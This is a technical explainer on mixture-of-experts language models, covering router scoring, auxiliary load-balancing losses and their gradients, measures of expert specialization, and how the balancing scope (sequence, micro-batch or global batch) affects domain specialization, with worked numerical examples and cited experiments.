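# Load Balancing and Expert Specialization in Mixture-of-Experts Training

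## How tokens are assigned to experts, and what balance and specialization mean

A large language model is a stack of layers. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, a layer first runs self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers with several parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

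A mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters while the computation per token stays nearly fixed. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token. Its expert layers send each token to 8 of 256 experts, according to Li (2026) in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. The smaller Mixtral 8×7B sends each token to 2 of 8.

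A small learned function, the router, assigns each token to experts. Without correction, it tends to use the same few experts, so training usually includes some pressure towards equal shares of tokens. But a large set of experts is useful only if the experts learn to do different things, and this pressure can work against that. How serious the conflict is depends on what "equal" and "different" mean, and researchers have used both words for several quantities.

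### From token vector to layer output

Take one token as it arrives at an expert layer, with vector $u$. The layer has $N$ experts, and the router holds one vector $e_i$ for each of them, of the same length as $u$. The router first computes the dot product $u \cdot e_i$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), which is large when the vectors point the same way. A function $G$ then turns these $N$ numbers into routing scores:

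$$s_i = G(u \cdot e_i)$$

$G$ is usually a softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them sum to 1, or a sigmoid, which maps each number separately to a value between 0 and 1. Top-k selection keeps the experts with the $k$ highest scores. For those experts the gate value $g_i$ equals $s_i$, and for all others it is zero. The output is the old vector plus the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

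$$h = u + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \, \mathrm{FFN}_i(u)$$

Here $\mathrm{FFN}_i$ is the $i$-th expert. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) defines the layer this way, and most other designs differ from it only in details.

Suppose there are four experts, $k = 2$, the token vector is $u = (1, 2)$, and the router's vectors are $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their dot products with $u$ are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax raises $e$ to each of these powers, which gives 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, and divides by their sum, so the routing scores are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 have the two highest scores, so they process the token, and experts 3 and 4 compute nothing. If expert 1 outputs $(1, 0)$ and expert 2 outputs $(1, 1)$, the weighted sum is $0.64 \cdot (1,0) + 0.24 \cdot (1,1) = (0.88, 0.24)$. The layer adds this to $u$ and passes on $h = (1.88, 2.24)$.

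Some designs rescale the gate values. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) divides the two winning scores by their sum, which would turn 0.64 and 0.24 into 0.73 and 0.27. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid would give scores of 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, with the same two winners. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the sigmoid because its baseline model did better with it than with the softmax.

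The zero gate values also affect training, which adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would alter the model's error. Because expert 3's gate value is zero, small changes to its parameters would not alter the output, so it learns nothing from this token. The router learns through the gate values, which vary smoothly with its vectors. The selection step is yes-or-no, so it gives the router nothing to learn from.

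### Two reasons to spread the tokens

One reason to spread tokens across the experts is to keep them all learning. At the start of training the experts are nearly interchangeable, and chance gives some of them slightly higher scores. Those experts receive more tokens and improve faster, which raises their scores further. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues observed this loop in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) and called the imbalance "self-reinforcing". The loop ends in routing collapse, in which a few experts receive nearly all tokens and the others stop learning.

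They trained a language model with 256 experts, using 4 for each word, under several strengths of balancing. With no balancing, the busiest expert received 17.80 times the average load, or about 28% of all words, where an even split would have given it 1.6%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 in the five runs with some balancing. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7 in the same series of experiments, so collapse had removed roughly all the benefit of the larger model's additional 224 experts. Across the five balanced runs, the busiest expert's load ranged from 1.07 to 1.47 times the average, but perplexity hardly changed, so in this experiment balancing the load more evenly than was needed to avoid collapse brought no measurable improvement in quality.

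The loop should not be eliminated entirely, because small early advantages are also how experts come to differ. All experts share an architecture and training procedure, so it is not obvious why they diverge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, studied this on an artificial classification task with clustered data. They proved that any single expert of the kind they considered misclassifies at least one example in eight, while a mixture of nonlinear experts trained by gradient descent reaches nearly perfect accuracy. Each expert specializes in at least one cluster, determined by its random initial weights. Linear experts could have represented the same solution, but training did not find it, and neither the experts nor the router became diverse enough. The proof covers only a toy problem and small networks, but it suggests that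 a balancing method should keep the loop from causing collapse and otherwise leave it alone.

The other reason for balancing the load concerns hardware. The experts of a large model do not fit on one processor, so engineers spread them across several devices, which is called expert parallelism. Each token's vector is sent to the devices that hold its experts, and the results are sent back. The layer cannot finish until every device has finished. Suppose four devices hold one expert each, and 1,000 tokens go to one expert each, split 400, 250, 200 and 150. An even split would give each device 250 tokens. Because the busiest device has 400, the step takes 1.6 times as long, ignoring communication time, and the other three devices are idle for part of it.

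Because of hardware limits, many systems also fix in advance how many tokens an expert can process. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) sets this capacity at the even share times a safety factor. With a factor of 1.25, each expert in the example has room for 312 tokens, so 88 of the 400 do not fit. Those tokens skip the experts and move on with their vectors unchanged. However, the paper reports that after adding a balancing loss, an extra term in the training loss that penalizes uneven load, typically fewer than 1% of tokens overflowed.

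The two reasons call for different amounts of balance. For speed, only the total load on each device matters. If two devices hold the four experts above, with the 400-token and 150-token experts together, the devices process 550 and 450 tokens, and the delay shrinks from 60% to 10%. When all of a layer's experts share one device, the hardware reason disappears. Dai and colleagues trained their 16-billion-parameter model that way and kept only a very weak balancing loss to guard against collapse. They found that a stronger loss would have harmed the model without any gain in speed.

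The concern about collapse came first. Shazeer and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Eigen and others with describing it and with imposing a hard limit early in training to avoid it. They used two soft penalties, one to even out the sum of gate values per expert and one to even out the number of examples. They used both because an expert can receive a few examples with large gate values or many with small ones. Lepikhin and colleagues brought expert layers with top-2 selection into a 600-billion-parameter translation Transformer spread over 2,048 processors. They used a single balancing loss and a capacity limit. Fedus and colleagues then cut the selection to one expert per token, despite an earlier conjecture that the router could not learn without comparing at least two.

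### Load and MaxVio

An expert's load is its share of the token assignments over some stated set of tokens. When $T$ tokens choose $k$ experts each, there are $kT$ assignments in all. In the four-device example $k$ is 1, and the loads are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.25. Wang and colleagues summarize such a list by its maximal violation, or MaxVio:

$$\mathrm{MaxVio} = \frac{\text{highest load} - \text{mean load}}{\text{mean load}} = \frac{0.40 - 0.25}{0.25} = 0.6$$

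A MaxVio of 0 means perfect balance. The maximum is $N/k - 1$, which is 3 here, and occurs when every token has the same expert among its $k$. The 17.80-fold overload in the 2017 experiment corresponds to a MaxVio of 16.80, out of a possible 63. In their one-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues measured 0.72 with a balancing loss and 0.04 with bias balancing, which adjusts the selection of experts instead of the training loss.

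Those two values come from counts over a whole validation set. The same paper also computes MaxVio within single training batches, which is more informative about speed because devices wait for each other in each batch. A MaxVio value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set of tokens it was computed on.

MaxVio also reflects only the busiest expert's load. Loads of 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 and 0 give the same 0.6 as before, although one expert now receives nothing. MaxVio suits the hardware reason for balancing, because the busiest expert determines the speed. For the learning reason, it also helps to look at the lowest loads, or at the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean), which is 0.37 for the first list and 0.66 for the second.

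### What specialization can mean

Dai and colleagues define expert specialization as each expert acquiring focused knowledge that does not overlap with that of other experts. This definition concerns what experts have learned, but much of the evidence in the field concerns which tokens they receive. Assignment specialization is the degree to which an expert receives particular kinds of token more often than other experts do. Functional specialization is the degree to which experts compute different things, regardless of which tokens they receive.

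Experts can specialize in which tokens they receive without specializing in what they compute. Suppose a model has two experts, A and B, and each token is a single number, positive if it comes from computer code and negative if it comes from prose. The router sends positive numbers to A and negative numbers to B, each with a score of 0.9, and both experts have learned to multiply by 3. The code token 2 goes to A, which contributes $0.9 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 5.4$, and the prose token −2 goes to B, which contributes −5.4. If half the tokens are code, both loads are 0.5 and MaxVio is zero. Assignment specialization is complete, but swapping the experts, or using A for everything, would not change any output. If B had instead learned to multiply by −1, a swap would change 5.4 to −1.8, and the experts would be functionally specialized as well.

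Decisive routing, in which one expert scores far above the rest, is also a separate property. If the winning scores in the example dropped from 0.9 to 0.51, every token would still go to the same expert, but the winning expert would barely outscore the other. If the scores stayed at 0.9 but the experts were identical, the routing would be decisive, but the choice of expert would make no difference. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) lists decisive routing and functionally disjoint experts as two properties of a well-behaved layer. Indecisive routing can hinder specialization because it can send two nearly identical tokens to different experts, which then train on similar material, with little to make them diverge.

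In trained models, assignment specialization usually means that each expert receives a characteristic mix of small, largely unrelated topics, rather than a single domain such as mathematics or law. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 text features that best predicted the selection of each expert and grouped them by meaning. If each expert served one domain, its features would fall into a single group. In a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for features drawn at random.

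Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured both the inputs and outputs of experts in the open model OLMoE-1B-7B. They compared the tokens each expert received with the average for its layer, and looked at which next words its output made more likely. Output differences rose sharply in late layers, most of all when they sorted words into very fine categories. One late expert, for instance, mainly promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They call the output measure functional specialization, but this is a weaker sense of the term than the one used here. The two experts in the model above are identical, but this kind of measure would rate them as highly specialized because their different inputs lead A to produce only positive numbers and B only negative ones.

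Measuring the effect of removing an expert has a similar weakness. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measures how much the model's loss rises when one expert's output is set to zero. The paper also warns that experts that share no tokens may learn similar functions. In the small model, zeroing B would ruin the output for every prose token, even though A could have done the same work. The test shows that the model relies on an expert, but another expert may still have learned the same function.

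Sending tokens to the wrong experts tests more directly whether experts are interchangeable. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) reports a test that shuffles the router's vectors within one layer, so that tokens meant for one expert go to another. Perplexity rose whichever layer the researchers shuffled, so the experts were not interchangeable. The effect was modest in *UniPool* (2026), where researchers replaced the router of a single layer in the deeper half of three production models with uniformly random choice. Average accuracy over five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. The remaining layers' routers still worked normally and may have softened the drop, so the result suggests a limit on what one layer's choice of experts contributes but is weak evidence about routing in the model as a whole.

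## The auxiliary balancing loss and how it can blur experts

Most systems balance the load by adding a balancing loss to the task loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In the form that Fedus and colleagues gave it, the total is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{bal}}, \qquad L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the load of expert $i$ and $P_i$ is its mean routing score, both over the same $T$ tokens. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the balancing loss counts.

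With four experts and softmax scores, the balancing loss is near 4 if the router sends every token to expert 1 with a score near 1. If the loads and the mean scores are both 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is $4 \cdot (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 1.2$. With an even load, it is exactly 1, because every $f_i$ is 1/4 and the mean scores add up to 1.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still gives this as the common form, and warns that a larger weight can harm the main task. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.01 as a usual weight. Weights from different papers are hard to compare, though. When each token uses eight experts, defining $f_i$ as the fraction of tokens that use expert $i$, rather than as its share of the assignments, makes the values sum to 8 instead of 1, so the same $\alpha$ has eight times the effect.

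### How the loss moves tokens

Training moves each parameter a small step against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. No gradient passes through the load $f_i$, because it is a count of selections, and a tiny change in the router's vectors doesn't change that count unless two scores tie. Training therefore treats $f_i$ as a constant. The mean score $P_i$ varies smoothly with the router's vectors, so the gradient of the balancing loss comes entirely through $P_i$.

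To see what this gradient does to one token, write $z_j$ for the dot product of the token's vector with the router's vector for expert $j$ (often called a logit), and $p_j$ for the softmax score that results. Raising $z_j$ raises $p_j$ at the rate $p_j(1 - p_j)$ and lowers every other score $p_i$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. One token makes up $1/T$ of each mean score, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{N}{T}\Big[f_j\, p_j(1-p_j) - \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\, p_i p_j\Big] = \frac{N}{T}\, p_j \Big(f_j - \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i p_i\Big)$$

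The last sum is the experts' average load, weighted by this token's scores. Training lowers $z_j$ if expert $j$'s load is above that average and raises it if the load is below.

Suppose the loads are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a token has scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average load weighted by the token's scores is $0.28 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.34$.

| Expert | Load $f_j$ | Score $p_j$ | $f_j - 0.34$ | $p_j(f_j - 0.34)$ | Effect on $z_j$ |
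|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.042 | falls |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.004 | rises slightly |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.14 | −0.014 | rises |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.024 | rises most |

Multiplying the fifth column by $4/T$ gives the gradients, which always sum to zero. The loss moves this token towards Expert 2, although Expert 2 already has more than the even share of 0.25, because most of the token's score currently goes to a busier expert.

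The push is weaker on tokens for which the router already gives one expert a score close to 1. With scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the value for expert 1 drops from 0.042 to about 0.006. The loss therefore acts mainly on tokens whose scores are spread more evenly across experts.

The push is driven by $f_j$, which carries no information about whether expert $j$ suits the token. Two tokens with the same scores receive the same push towards expert 4, even if expert 4 would handle one of them well and the other badly. Only the task loss can distinguish these cases, and it provides no direct evidence about expert 4 until a token is routed there, since an unselected expert computes nothing.

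With a sigmoid in place of the softmax, the scores no longer sum to a fixed total. The gradient becomes $(N/T)\, f_j\, s_j(1 - s_j)$, which is never negative, so the loss lowers the score of every expert with any load. When scores are equal, it lowers the busiest expert's score fastest.

### Why the value of the loss is a poor measure of balance

It is not obvious that minimizing a product of loads and scores should even out the loads. A blog post in *English (unofficial) translations of posts at kexue.fm* remarks that papers usually cite the loss without proof, and derives it from a more natural starting point. Imbalance can be written as the squared distance between the loads and the even share, as in *MoE Tour*, a translation of a later post in the series:

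$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2$$

This has no useful gradient, because the $f_i$ are counts. A straight-through estimator treats $f_i$, for the gradient only, as if it changed exactly as $P_i$ does. The gradient is then the sum of $(f_i - 1/N)$ times the gradient of $P_i$. The mean scores $P_i$ always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the $1/N$ term drops out. This leaves the gradient of $\sum f_i P_i$, the balancing loss without its factor $N$, with the loads $f_i$ held fixed.

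In this derivation, the auxiliary loss serves to produce a particular gradient, and its value need not mean much. Two common claims are wrong because they rely on that value.

Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, consider the case where all the mean scores are equal. The loss then has the same value whatever the loads are, and they conclude that it "fails to push" towards balance. The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow. Take two experts and four tokens, three with scores (0.6, 0.4) and one with scores (0.2, 0.8). Both mean scores are 0.5 and the loss is 1, although expert 1 receives three of the four tokens. For each of those three, the gradient on expert 1's logit is

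$$\frac{2}{4} \cdot 0.6 \cdot (0.75 - 0.55) = 0.06$$

and the gradient on expert 2's is −0.06. The loss therefore pushes these tokens from expert 1 towards expert 2. Its value does not depend on the loads here, but training never varies the loads directly. It varies the scores, and the loss does depend on those.

The example shows that equal mean scores do not always bring equal loads. Wang and Kantarcioglu ask whether they might, which would make $f_i$ redundant. A loss built from the scores alone, such as the sum of squared mean scores in *LoRA-Mixer* (2025), would not push the loads toward balance in the example.

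The other claim is that an even load gives the loss its lowest value. Wang and Kantarcioglu state it, and a comment in the pseudocode by Fedus and colleagues suggests something similar: that minimizing the product drives both the loads and the mean scores to uniform. *MoETTA* (2025) even offers a proof that the loss cannot fall below 1 when each token uses one expert. Again two experts and four tokens are enough to refute it. Let three tokens have scores (0.51, 0.49) and one have (0.01, 0.99). The loads are 0.75 and 0.25, the mean scores are 0.385 and 0.615, and

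$$L_{\text{bal}} = 2 \cdot (0.75 \cdot 0.385 + 0.25 \cdot 0.615) = 0.885$$

The proof starts from the fact that a winning score is at least $1/N$. The average winning score is therefore also at least $1/N$, but $P_i$ includes the scores of tokens that went to other experts. In the example, expert 1 wins most tokens narrowly and loses one by a wide margin, so it has the higher load and the lower mean score. The bound of 1 holds whenever experts with higher loads also have higher mean scores, which is probably the usual case.

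Training would not settle at a loss of 0.885, because the gradient still moves the three narrow tokens towards expert 2. Once their scores cross over to (0.49, 0.51), all four tokens go to expert 2 and the loss jumps to 1.26. A low balancing loss does not guarantee even loads, so checking a model's balance requires counting the tokens each expert receives.

### When equal load conflicts with specialization

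Several papers describe the balancing loss as inherently in conflict with specialization. According to *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025), specialization needs sharply peaked scores, but the loss works mainly by penalizing high scores. *LoRA-Mixer* argues that the squared form of the loss has its unique minimum when mean scores are equal, and infers from this that balancing losses hinder specialization.

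The gradient does not support such a general conclusion. When the load is even, every $f_j$ is $1/N$, and so is the weighted average that the gradient subtracts from it. The gradient is then zero for every token, however peaked its scores. Experts can also have equal mean scores even when the scores for individual tokens are peaked.

If text consists of four equally common types of token, and each of a layer's four experts processes one type with a score near 1, then the loads and mean scores are equal and specialization by type is complete. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* proves more generally that, even if the experts must be strongly distinct, equal groups of tokens and matching router vectors can be constructed to give perfect balance. But the proof only shows that such groups exist, and in real text the groups that would suit the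 experts need not be equal in size.

Suppose the four types now make up 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the tokens. One expert per type would give a MaxVio of 1. Equal loads would require each expert to take 25% of the tokens. The equal split that mixes the types least divides the most common type between two experts, gives the 25% type its own expert, and sends the 15% and 10% types to the fourth. Two experts then duplicate each other, and the fourth has to learn two types.

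The duplication may be harmless if the most common type has useful subdivisions. If that type is computer code, for example, one expert could handle Python and the other could handle all other languages. But if its tokens are all alike, the router has to split them by some irrelevant difference between their vectors. Tokens near the boundary of that split can switch back and forth between experts as the two losses compete, a problem that *Input Domain Aware MoE* also describes.

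Using more experts would remove the mixing in this example. With 20 experts taking 5% each, the four types would fill exactly ten, five, three and two experts. But the most common type would then occupy ten experts, so avoiding duplication would depend even more on whether that type can be usefully divided.

The relevant shares are those within the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which the system counts load. *Demons in the Detail*, by Qiu, Huang and colleagues, points out that training frameworks usually count load within a micro-batch, the small group of texts that one device processes at a time. Such a group can be far more lopsided than the training data as a whole.

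### The proposed feedback loop

In the example with unequal types, balancing causes a fixed amount of duplication and mixing. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that the damage also reinforces itself. They study post-training, when developers adapt a finished model to narrower material such as mathematics. A few kinds of token dominate such data, so equal loads suit it poorly.

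They argue that the balancing loss sends tokens to unsuitable experts, so the experts train on overlapping sets of tokens, receive similar gradients, and come to produce similar outputs. In their account, the router then has little basis for choosing one expert over another, so its scores become flatter. This makes selection close to random, which sends still more tokens to unsuitable experts.

The formulas imply that mismatched tokens can alter an expert, since an expert learns from every token it processes. Guo and colleagues add that the balancing loss does not depend on the experts' parameters, so it can affect experts only through the tokens they receive. This is true within one layer, but the vectors that reach layer 10 depend on the experts in layer 1. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that the balancing loss therefore sends gradients to all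 parameters, and questions whether the networks in layer 1 should be trained to balance the load in layer 10. The loss can thus also interfere with experts without involving mismatched tokens.

The idea that experts become similar when they process overlapping sets of tokens is an assumption. When the router sends a token to several experts, the layer adds up their outputs, and the task loss depends only on the sum. Two experts that often process the same tokens could learn to supply different parts of that sum. They also start from different random weights, so training on similar tokens does not necessarily make them alike.

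The formulas support part of the next step, from similar experts to flat scores. Suppose a token uses two experts whose scores sum to 1. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rates at which the task loss would change if expert 1's or expert 2's output counted for more. The gradient of the task loss on expert 1's logit is then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial z_1} = p_1 p_2 (a_1 - a_2)$$

If both experts compute the same thing, $a_1$ equals $a_2$ and the gradient vanishes. As Guo and colleagues correctly note, the router then has no signal for choosing between them. However, a zero gradient leaves the scores unchanged rather than flattening them. The balancing loss still acts on the scores, but only until the load is even. A router can therefore keep scoring one of two identical experts much higher than the other, as in the earlier example where one expert received code, the other received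 prose, and both multiplied by 3.

The self-reinforcement that leads to collapse when unrestrained also drives experts apart, which counteracts blurring. Guo and colleagues show how the balancing loss could blur the experts, but they do not derive that this effect outweighs self-reinforcement. They propose two extra losses that push expert outputs and routing scores apart, which could help even if the blurring effect were weak.

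An early experiment also suggests that flat routing can have causes other than the balancing loss. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) trained Switch Transformers (Fedus et al.) with and without the loss. The loss cut the imbalance from around 10% to below 0.4%, but the router's average confidence settled at about 0.55 to 0.60 in both cases, and the paper calls the routing random either way. The balancing loss therefore cannot have caused the flat routing in these models, though they were small and of an older design.

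### Experiments that vary the weight

If the balancing loss blurs experts, reducing its weight should help, at least until collapse sets in. While developing OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues compared a weight of 0.01 with no balancing loss. Within a few billion tokens, the model with the loss did better on both training and validation data. The training loss in this comparison excluded the balancing term. Without the balancing loss, the first expert layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later received some tokens, but the others stayed largely unused.

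They nevertheless suspect that the loss limits specialization. They write that forcing the model to use all experts about equally could keep experts from specializing in particular domains, and that this could explain why some earlier studies found little specialization. The loss also makes it hard for the model to develop a generally useful expert that most tokens would choose. They did not test these suspicions or try any weight between 0 and 0.01. Their finished model, trained with the loss at 0.01, showed clear specialization by domain and vocabulary, so the loss does not prevent assignment specialization at that weight, though it may still reduce it.

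Wang and colleagues tested balancing-loss weights of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0. Low weights led to poor balance and routing collapse, while high weights kept the load under control but made the model's predictions notably worse. They settled on 0.001 as a compromise, which gave their one-billion-parameter model a perplexity of 9.56. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) had already reported that changing the weight could move a Switch Transformer's perplexity on Reddit text by up to about one point.

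The same experiments allow a rough estimate of how much damage the loss does at a well-chosen weight. When Wang and colleagues balanced the load without any added gradient, perplexity fell by only 0.06. With a softmax instead of a sigmoid, and a weight of 0.0003 that they had tuned for the lowest perplexity, the difference was 0.005. A tuned balancing loss thus did little damage to these models. The sweep does not show what causes the damage at high weights, because Wang and colleagues measured perplexity and load, and not what the experts had learned. Either blurred experts or gradients that disturb earlier layers would explain the result.

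Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, found almost the opposite pattern. Across models with 50 to 300 million active parameters, they compared weights of 0.01 and 0.0001, each with and without bias balancing. They report that the lower weight without bias balancing was the worst setting at every scale, and that it also left the load least balanced among the runs without a bias. But in a caption to the same results, they describe most settings as comparable up to 512 experts. The differences were therefore probably small, but raising the weight a hundredfold did no visible harm.

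Several differences between the two studies could account for this. Li and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, far fewer than Wang and colleagues used, so poorly balanced experts had less time to recover. The two papers also scale the loss differently, so a weight of 0.01 may not be equally strong in both. Li and colleagues compared only two weights and could have missed a better one in between. Neither group reported a measure of specialization.

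*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measures assignment specialization as the mutual information between a text's domain and the selected expert, which is how much knowing the expert reduces uncertainty about the domain. It is zero when every domain uses the experts in the same proportions. Raising the balancing loss's weight from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.4 made the load more even, but each increase also reduced the mutual information. When the researchers shuffled the domain labels as a check, the measure fell to 0.04% of the maximum possible for seven equally common domains, so the original values were not just noise. This is direct evidence that a stronger balancing loss reduces assignment specialization, although 0.08 and 0.4 are far above the usual weights.

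Balancing unequal domains always loses some information, but the loss can be modest. In the example with types at 50, 25, 15 and 10%, one expert per type gives a mutual information of 1.21, and the tidiest equal split gives 1.04, or 14% less. All of the loss comes from the expert that handles two types. The two duplicate experts lose no information, because either one still identifies its type with certainty. Mutual information can therefore reveal that balancing has mixed domains within experts, but not whether it has produced experts that do the same job.

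## Balancing within a sequence, a micro-batch or the whole batch

Developers can calculate each load $f_i$ in the balancing loss over the tokens in one sequence (a stretch of training text, usually a few thousand tokens long), a micro-batch, or the global batch, which contains all the sequences used for one parameter update. This choice, called the balancing scope, largely determines whether experts can specialize in a domain such as law or mathematics.

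### An example with eight experts

Suppose a layer has eight experts and sends each token to one of them. A batch consists of four sequences of 800 tokens each: one of code, one of mathematics, one of law and one of fiction. If the system balances every sequence separately, each expert should receive 100 tokens from each sequence, for a total of 400. If the system balances only the batch as a whole, each expert should still receive 400 tokens, but they can all come from the same sequence. Experts 1 and 2 can process all the code, experts 3 and 4 all the mathematics, and so on.

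The balancing loss rates this second arrangement very differently depending on the scope. Let every token have a score of 0.65 for the expert it goes to and 0.05 for each of the other seven. Within the code sequence, experts 1 and 2 each have a load of 0.5 and a mean score of 0.35, and the other six have a load of zero. The loss for that sequence is

$$8 \cdot (0.5 \cdot 0.35 + 0.5 \cdot 0.35) = 2.8$$

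and the other three sequences give the same value. Over the whole batch, every load and every mean score is 1/8, so the loss is 1.

The gradients differ in the same way. As the previous section showed, the gradient on expert $j$'s logit is proportional to $p_j$ times the difference between $f_j$ and the average load weighted by the token's scores. For a code token that goes to expert 1, the weighted average within the code sequence is $0.5 \cdot 0.65 + 0.5 \cdot 0.05 = 0.35$. Both code experts have loads above that, so the loss lowers their logits and raises those of the other six, which moves code towards the experts for mathematics, law and fiction. When loads are counted over the batch, every $f_j$ equals the weighted average, so the gradient is zero.

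Balancing over a wider scope loosens the constraint only if the scope includes different kinds of text. A micro-batch containing the code sequence and the mathematics sequence has a loss of 1.6, between the two values above, but one containing two code sequences has a loss of 2.8 again.

Balancing within each sequence still allows some kinds of specialization. For example, one expert could process all the punctuation if punctuation makes up about an eighth of every sequence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why most earlier studies found experts that specialized in particular tokens but hardly any that specialized in domains.

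A single sequence can also contain several domains, because developers often fill it with short documents. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoE Routing Testbed* that this packing helps only a little. Documents in Dolma3, an open collection of training text, average 1,650 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about five of them. By comparison, the batches in their own experiments contained 64 sequences in small runs and 2,240 in large ones. Some developers also deliberately fill a sequence from one domain to control the mix of their data.

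### Counting across devices

The balancing loss has a narrow scope largely because training runs in parallel. Each device computes this loss on its own micro-batch, and the training framework then averages the results. For models with billions of parameters, a micro-batch often holds only a few sequences, so this comes close to balancing each sequence separately.

In 2025 Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, proposed a small change that widens the scope. Let there be $M$ devices. Device $j$ counts the loads $f_i^j$ and computes the mean scores $P_i^j$ over its own tokens. The usual loss is then

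$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \Big( N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^j P_i^j \Big)$$

In the new version, the devices first exchange their loads and average them, which gives every device the same $\bar f_i$. Each device then computes its loss from these shared loads and its own mean scores. Averaging over the devices, as before, gives

$$L_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \Big( N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i P_i^j \Big) = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i \Big( \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P_i^j \Big) = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i \bar P_i$$

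The second step works because $\bar f_i$ is the same on every device, so it can move outside the average. This leaves the mean score over all devices, $\bar P_i$, inside. If every device has the same number of tokens, the result is exactly the loss for all their tokens together.

The mean scores can stay local because the gradient passes only through them. Each device computes the gradient for its own tokens, and training averages the gradients across devices anyway. In the example, with one sequence per device, the device with the code sequence replaces its loads of 0.5, 0.5 and six zeros with eight loads of 1/8. Its loss falls from 2.8 to 1, although it has processed only that sequence. The devices exchange only one number per expert in each layer, far less data than the scores and selections of every token. An earlier paper on a model called GRIN had proposed the same synchronization but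 did not test its effect separately.

The exchange covers only the tokens that the devices process at the same time. When there are too few devices to process the whole batch at once, the system uses gradient accumulation, which means it works through the batch in several rounds and adds up the gradients before updating the parameters. During the first round, the counts from later rounds do not exist yet. Qiu and colleagues therefore keep a buffer with a running count for each expert. In every round, they add the new counts from all devices to the buffer and compute the loads from the running counts. They reset the buffer to zero after the parameter update.

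The buffer only approximates the global loss, because early rounds use fewer tokens than later ones. If a system processes 1,024 sequences in eight rounds of 128, the first round uses loads from 128 sequences and the last uses loads from all 1,024. On average, a round uses loads from 576 sequences.

### The gain from wider scope

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with 64 experts in the smallest and 160 in the other two. The router selected four experts for each token. They set no capacity limit, so every token reached its selected experts. The table shows the models' perplexities on held-out text and their percentage accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

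| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences counted | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

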